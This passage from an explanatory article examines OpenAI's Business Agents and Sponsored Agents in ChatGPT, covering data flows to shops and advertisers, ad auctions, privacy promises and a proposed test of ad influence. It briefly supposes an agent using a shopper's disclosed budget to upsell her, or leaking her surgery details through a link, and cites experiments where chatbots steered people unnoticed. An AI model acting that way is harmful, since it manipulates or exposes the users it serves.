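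OpenAI is more specific about apps, which other companies build to work in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if Memory is on, relevant memories. It may also receive the user's IP address, device information and approximate location, sometimes including a postal code. The company behind the app handles this data under its own privacy policy.

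Those rules are for apps and don't show what a Business Agent receives. An app can send information to another company's computers, but if OpenAI gave Harbour's agent the shopper's earlier conversation, that information would stay with OpenAI. Nobody at Harbour could read it unless OpenAI or the agent passed it on.

Giving the agent this information could still affect the shopper. Suppose she told ChatGPT she could spend up to $140, and Harbour has instructed its agent to suggest the most expensive suitable pair within a customer's budget. If the agent had the earlier conversation, it could recommend a $139 pair straight away. Harbour would never learn her budget, but she might spend $24 more than on the $115 pair.

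An agent could also reveal information through a link, because a web address can contain extra text, such as the size a customer has chosen. If the agent put the shopper's budget or surgery in the address, Harbour's website would receive that detail when she clicked. There is no public evidence that Business Agents do this. OpenAI could prevent it by letting agents use only the links in a shop's feed.

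A shopper could test whether information carries over from ChatGPT to the agent by telling ChatGPT an unusual budget, such as $137, and later asking the agent what it was. A correct answer would almost certainly mean the figure had carried over. If the agent said it didn't know, that would be weaker evidence that the figure hadn't carried over, because a language model can be wrong about what information it has.

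### What the shop's website receives

If the shopper follows the agent's link to buy Harbour's shoes, her browser has to request the page from Harbour's website. This gives Harbour some information even if she doesn't buy anything.

The request comes from her IP address, the network address that Harbour's system needs to send the page back. An IP address often reveals a person's internet provider and rough location, but not usually their name. Her browser also sends technical details, such as its version and her preferred language, and may identify the site she came from.

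A link in an agent chat may contain a referral tag, a label in the web address that records where a visitor came from. The Business Hub link in OpenAI's launch announcement, for example, has tags that record the company's blog as the source and the Business Agents launch as the campaign. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published which tags, if any, it adds to links in agent chats.

Harbour's website can then store a cookie, a small piece of data that her browser sends back on later visits. This lets the site keep shoes in her basket or recognise her next week. If she is signed in to a Harbour account, the site can immediately connect this visit with her name and previous orders.

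At checkout she has to provide much more, because Harbour can't deliver shoes to an IP address.

| What she does | What Harbour may receive | Whose privacy policy applies |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the page | IP address, browser details and perhaps a referral tag | Harbour's |
| Looks around the site | Cookie data, pages viewed and items in her basket | Harbour's, and that of any tracking company it uses |
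| Enters her details | Name, email address, delivery address and perhaps a phone number | Harbour's |
| Pays $127 | The order and payment details, or only confirmation of payment | Harbour's and the payment company's |

Many shops use an outside company to take card payments, so the shop may never receive the full card number. The payment company has its own privacy policy. Changing a setting in ChatGPT doesn't affect the records that the shop or the payment company keeps.

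Harbour can learn more by combining these records. If it gets about one click a day from ChatGPT, and its website records only one visitor with a ChatGPT tag on Tuesday, it can match that visit to Tuesday's order for size 10 wide shoes. Harbour now knows that a named customer came from ChatGPT and can guess that she asked about wide fittings. If links from agents had their own tag, it would also know that she had used its agent. It still couldn't read her messages, so it wouldn't learn about her surgery this way.

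She could open a private browsing window and type Harbour's address herself, which would remove the referral tag and usually hide old cookies. This is worth doing if the purchase is sensitive, but most people buying running shoes probably won't mind the shop knowing how they found it.

### What OpenAI may learn from the purchase

Businesses can also send information to OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the 30 April version of the policy was the first to state explicitly that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers. According to the May version, OpenAI uses this data for purposes including measuring and improving the ads it shows Free and Go users.

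If Harbour advertises in ChatGPT and sends OpenAI this kind of data, OpenAI could learn that the shopper bought the shoes, even though she paid on Harbour's website. The policy doesn't establish that every advertiser sends purchase data, or that a shop does so just because it has a Business Agent.

ConductAtlas notes that the September policy's wording on browser data now refers to the in-app browser, which opens web pages inside an app. If Harbour's page opened inside ChatGPT, OpenAI might therefore also collect some information about her visit, depending on her settings. Opening the page in a separate browser would avoid this form of collection.

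OpenAI also shares limited information with marketing partners to promote its own products on other companies' sites. This is separate from giving shops access to chats. Users can opt out through a "Your Privacy Choices" link or through Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers send automatically to ask sites not to sell or share personal data.

### What the shopper gives the shop herself

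A shop may receive some personal data if the shopper approves. Constantin reports that the agent must get explicit approval, but doesn't describe how the request looks or which details an agent can pass on. Suppose Harbour's agent offered to have the shop email her when a sold-out size returned. A good request would show the exact email address and make clear that Harbour would receive it and use it only for that alert. She should be able to approve it without sending the rest of the conversation.

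After she agrees, Harbour has its own copy of her address. Deleting the agent chat from ChatGPT won't remove her address from Harbour's mailing list, so she has to ask Harbour to delete it. Several states give people the right to have companies delete their data, but these laws often exempt smaller businesses.

Messages sent through an ad may be an exception to the usual privacy promise. OpenAI said in its October help page that if someone chooses to message an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser "will only see the messages you send them directly". This means the advertiser can read those messages but not the rest of the person's ChatGPT history.

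This seems to conflict with the notice Kaziukėnas saw in Chewy's chat, but the two may describe different features. The help page predates the launch of Business Agents and doesn't name them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained which statement applies when an ad opens an agent chat. A shopper who arrives through an ad may want to read the notice in that chat before typing anything she wouldn't want the shop to read.

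She might also reveal a chat when she complains. If she sends Harbour a screenshot showing a promised refund, the shop sees everything in it, so she should crop out anything unrelated. If the dispute went to court, Harbour might seek the full conversation as evidence. The May policy allows OpenAI to disclose personal data when the law requires it.

### What holds OpenAI to its privacy promises

A company that breaks a clear privacy promise can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. In 2023, for example, the FTC required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million. The agency alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep users' health data private, then shared it with companies such as Facebook for advertising.

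"Business can't see your chats" is also a fairly clear promise. If OpenAI secretly gave Chewy the transcripts, the FTC could compare that specific statement with what OpenAI had done. The notice doesn't mention training, so the FTC would have a much weaker case if OpenAI trained models on agent chats. It would have to consider whether OpenAI's other statements, or the omission itself, had misled people.

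OpenAI can also change its policies. ConductAtlas had captured 20 versions of the US privacy policy by October, although some of the changes were small. The FTC warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of people's data could be unfair or deceptive, particularly if they applied the change to data they already had. The warning gives users some protection, but few shoppers will compare each new version with the previous one.

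In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, in a broader inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought privacy policies, among other documents.

A subpoena requires a company to provide documents or testimony and doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation. The inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI launched Business Agents, and the published reports don't connect it to the agents.

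## How a Business Agent becomes an advertisement

A business that wants more shoppers to reach its agent can pay for an ad that opens the agent. Rijo quotes OpenAI's launch offer to let businesses "sponsor their Business Agent and use it as the destination for ChatGPT Ads".

The paid format is older than the free one. Smartly, an advertising technology firm, runs ads on Meta's platforms that open a chat with a shopping agent when clicked. Before OpenAI had announced either format, Smartly's chief executive, Laura Desmond, suggested that OpenAI might copy these ads. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* repeats Smartly's claim that they drive five times more sales than Meta's basic ads. Because Smartly sells the format, the claim is a reason to test it but not a forecast of how it will perform in ChatGPT.

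In July 2026, Juozas Kaziukėnas found an "Agent" campaign type in OpenAI's advertising portal, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type*. Only select advertisers had it. OpenAI announced the test as Sponsored Agents on 16 September, with select advertisers in the United States. In late October, OpenAI's help centre still had an article on "early access", so an advertiser may not find the option in its account yet.

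### Buying the ad

The business first needs a Business Agent, so the limits on who can have one apply here too. It then opens an account in Ads Manager, OpenAI's portal for advertisers. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the business signs in with an OpenAI account tied to a work email address and adds its brand.

Next it sets a budget and writes the ad, which has a headline, a short description, an image and a destination. It can also write context hints, which describe the conversations where the ad might be relevant. Harbour might write "running shoes for wide feet". OpenAI warns that hints are not exact-match keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation.

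OpenAI reviews the advertiser, the ad and its destination, mostly with automated systems. If the ad passes, OpenAI's system selects when to show it using the current conversation, the ad and its hints, and, for users who allow personalisation, some of their wider activity in ChatGPT.

When several ads are eligible, OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It doesn't appear to have published the formula, but a common version multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Under that version, if Fellside bids $5 a click and scores 0.6, while Harbour bids $4 and scores 0.9, Harbour wins by 3.6 to 3.0.

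| Shop | Maximum bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellside | $5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Harbour | $4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Harbour wins despite its lower bid. It pays only what it needs to match Fellside's total, which is 3.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $3.33.

OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. Advertisers can also pay for views, or have the system target people who are likely to buy. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published separate prices for ads that open an agent. At the same price per click, these ads could cost more per website visit, because some people who open the chat won't go on to the website. If Harbour pays $3.33 each time someone opens the chat, and one person in four goes on to its website, each visit costs about $13. If one visitor in five then buys, Harbour spends about $67 on ads for each $115 pair of shoes it sells.

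### Two entrances to the same chat

A shopper sees the ad below ChatGPT's answer, marked as sponsored. If she clicks it, she enters a labelled conversation with the agent. OpenAI says this conversation is distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers and separate from the one the user started (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). She can ask questions and follow a link to the shop's website, as she could after arriving from its profile.

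| | Unpaid entrance | Paid entrance |
|---|---|---|
| What brings it up | ChatGPT names the shop, or the user looks for it | OpenAI's system selects the shop's ad |
| What the user clicks | "Start chat" on the profile | An ad below ChatGPT's answer |
| Label | Marks the chat as the business's agent | Marks the ad as sponsored, then labels the chat |
| Who can see it | Users the gradual release has reached | Adults on the Free and Go plans, where ads are available |
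| What the shop pays for | Nothing at launch | Clicks or views |

The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reported in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that a Sponsored Agent's chat is itself clearly marked as advertising. That would usefully supplement the ordinary agent label, because a shopper who returns to the chat a day later may not remember how she got there. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the wording of the advertising label for sponsored Business Agents.

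The two entrances can also compete. ChatGPT might recommend Harbour for free in its answer and show an ad for Fellside's agent immediately below. Harbour might then feel it has to buy ads to keep customers ChatGPT was already sending it.

### Does paying buy recommendations?

According to Constantin, OpenAI told Digiday, a marketing trade publication, that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends a business. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) makes a broader promise, that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The broader promise matters because a business could benefit from a warmer description or a higher place in a list even if ChatGPT recommended it no more often.

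The public evidence for both promises consists of OpenAI's own statements. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing businesses before and after they began sponsoring an agent. Even before ChatGPT carried ads, marketers in Digiday's *‘It’s like Google all over again’*, about the launch of Instant Checkout, questioned how chatbots rank products and how much merchants would be able to see.

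Outsiders could test whether buying ads increases a shop's mentions. They might recruit 40 online shops and pair those with similar goods and numbers of mentions. A coin toss would decide which shop in each pair starts buying ads. The researchers would record each shop's mentions in Business Hub for 28 days before the ads begin and 28 days after, then see which shop's mentions had grown more in each pair.

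If payment has no effect, the paying shop should be ahead in about ten of the 20 pairs. By chance, it would be ahead in 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence against OpenAI's claim. A result near ten would make a large boost unlikely, but a test of this size could easily miss a small one.

Deciding by coin toss which shops advertise matters because shops that choose to advertise differ from those that don't. They may already be growing, for example, or may have just rebuilt their websites. Without the coin toss, a rise in mentions would be weak evidence that advertising caused it.

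Advertising can raise a shop's mentions even if ChatGPT doesn't favour advertisers. People who see Harbour's ad may later ask ChatGPT about Harbour by name. OpenAI also tells advertisers how to open their landing pages to its web crawlers, which read websites automatically. A shop that had blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers might unblock them to get its ad approved, and ChatGPT could then cite pages it previously couldn't read. The researchers should have both shops in each pair open their sites and upload equally complete feeds before the first 28 days begin.

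They should also ask ChatGPT a fixed list of questions that name no shop, such as "Which running shoes suit wide feet?" This removes the effect of people searching for a brand they saw in an ad. Asking each question from both Free accounts and Plus accounts, which have no ads, would show whether answers differ on accounts that show ads. They would have to leave the ads themselves out of the comparison, or every shop that bought ads would appear to gain.

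OpenAI could test this claim far better than anyone else by comparing the answers to millions of similar questions about shops that had and hadn't paid. It could also let an outside auditor check the work. If the claim is true, publishing the result would do the company little harm.

### What an advertiser learns

Ads Manager shows how many times people saw an ad, how many clicked it, how much the shop spent, and how many conversions, such as purchases, followed. OpenAI says advertisers receive aggregate figures and have no access to users' chats, chat history, memories or personal details.

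These totals are more detailed than an unpaid agent's overall usage trends. Views and clicks refresh about every 15 minutes, and OpenAI doesn't mention a minimum number of people in its description of the reports. This makes it easier for a small shop to match a click with a particular visitor to its website.

| What the shop wants to know | Unpaid agent | Sponsored agent |
|---|---|---|
| How many people used the agent | Overall trends | Overall trends, plus clicks on the ad |
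| What led people to it | Discovery topics, for website citations only | Results for each ad, with a rough idea of the subject |
| Whether they bought | Only from the shop's own website records | Conversion totals, if the shop sets up measurement |
| What they typed | Not shown | Not shown, though OpenAI's wording on messages sent through ads is less clear |

An advertiser can put its own referral tags in the web address behind an ad, and these can suggest what a customer was discussing with ChatGPT. Suppose Harbour runs one ad with the hint "wide feet" and another with the hint "first marathon", and gives each its own tag. When someone arrives with the first tag and buys shoes, Harbour can infer that this named customer was probably asking about wide feet. Harbour could be wrong, since hints don't control exactly where ads appear, but the owner of an unpaid agent doesn't get this clue.

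This is simplest when an ad leads straight to a website. If the ad opens an agent instead, the tag would have to carry through the chat into the link the agent provides.

To count purchases, a shop can install the OpenAI Pixel, code on its website that reports visitors' actions to OpenAI, or use the Conversions API, which sends the information from the shop's own computers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads* also lets advertisers share data from Google Analytics, which measures website traffic. In each case, detailed information about shoppers goes mainly to OpenAI, which gives the shop totals in return.

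Advertisers can also use custom audiences. On most advertising platforms, this means uploading a list of customers for the platform to match with its users. If OpenAI's version works that way, a shop could advertise only to people who had bought orthopaedic insoles, and would know that everyone who clicked was on that list. OpenAI has promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", but it doesn't appear to have published a minimum audience size.

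Some advertisers may also receive names and contact details. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an agent that could collect the details of possible customers, known as leads. 최 reported that businesses using HubSpot, a system for managing customer relationships, can use it to follow up leads from ChatGPT ads. A Business Agent would need the shopper's explicit approval before passing on her details.

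### Ads and sensitive conversations

The 20 November version of OpenAI's ad policies keeps ads out of conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. It also excludes subjects such as political campaigning, gambling, weapons and terrorism.

Whether a conversation is eligible for ads depends on context. OpenAI says a passing reference doesn't necessarily make it ineligible. An ad might still appear if a shopper asks for running shoes and mentions that she had foot surgery in the spring, but one shouldn't appear if she describes how frightened she is that the operation has failed.

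OpenAI has also loosened these rules. In April, it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice, although it still blocks them in sensitive ones. Its February announcement still says that ads can't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". Search Engine Journal pointed out that OpenAI had updated that page three times without changing the sentence.

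An ad that opens an agent is still an ad, so the placement rules should apply to where it can appear. But they don't mention agents, and they cover the conversation before the click. If the shopper first describes her fears about surgery to Harbour's agent, she has already clicked the ad, and the placement rules can't block it. They also don't stop ChatGPT from naming a business in a sensitive conversation, or stop the user from opening that business's agent without an ad. Once the shopper is talking to the agent, she has to rely on the rules for agents and OpenAI's general ban on exploiting vulnerable people.

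The policy also forbids ads from linking "directly to messaging chats or groups", although a sponsored agent is itself a chat. The rule probably targets outside messaging services, where scammers can avoid review. OpenAI presumably exempts its own format, but the published text doesn't include that exception.

OpenAI also refuses ads whose landing pages it can't review. It can read a web page before approving an ad, but an agent writes a new reply to every question. OpenAI could test an agent with sample questions and monitor it afterwards, but it doesn't appear to have explained how it reviews agents.

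### The money and the incentive

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to about $25 in some deals, and the minimum commitment fell from $250,000 to $50,000. In May, OpenAI let American businesses buy ads themselves. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that advertising had reached an annual run rate of $1 billion. OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers at that point and 100,000 by November.

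A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so $1 billion means about $83 million a month. OpenAI's goals were $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even if ads had earned the August rate from their first day, OpenAI would have taken in about $550 million by the end of that month. To reach its 2026 goal, it would then have needed about $490 million a month for the rest of the year, roughly six times the August rate.

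That gives OpenAI a strong reason to find more places for ads and to make each click worth more. Sponsored agents could help with both, especially if a chat turns more clicks into sales.

OpenAI could have a conflict of interest even without selling recommendations. When an ad is sold by the click, OpenAI earns nothing if ChatGPT's answer satisfies the shopper so fully that they don't click. An answer that lists three shoes but leaves out their return policies might send more people to an agent. There is no evidence that OpenAI writes answers this way, but the test of mentions described above wouldn't detect such omissions, because every shop would still appear as often as before.

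One person in the industry told 최 that OpenAI seemed to want to turn users' questions and comparisons themselves into points of contact for advertising. This is an opportunity for marketers, but shoppers may reasonably dislike it, since they asked the questions to get advice.

OpenAI argues that ads help pay for free and low-cost access to ChatGPT, and that people who dislike them have ways to avoid them. It also argues that ads can be more useful in a conversation, because people explain what they want and what limits they have. This is plausible when, for example, a small shop sells the right shoe but ChatGPT left it out of its answer. An agent can also improve on an ordinary ad, because the shopper can ask whether the shoe comes in a wide fitting before visiting the website.

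In March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads, which is encouraging, but it didn't give the figures. Steady trust is also weak evidence that ads don't sway people unfairly, because most participants in the e-book experiments didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them.

OpenAI cites an online shop whose ads brought in three times their cost in sales over 28 days. This return doesn't account for other costs, so a shop could achieve it and still lose money. If Harbour spent $100 on ads, sold $300 of shoes and kept 30% of the price after paying for the shoes and delivery, it would have $90, which is $10 less than it spent on the ads.

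OpenAI has a good commercial reason to keep its promise about recommendations. If people believed that shops could pay to be recommended in ChatGPT's answers, many would stop asking it what to buy, and the ads below those answers would lose much of their value. But this deters OpenAI from breaking the promise only if people would find out, so an independent test would be more useful than another assurance.
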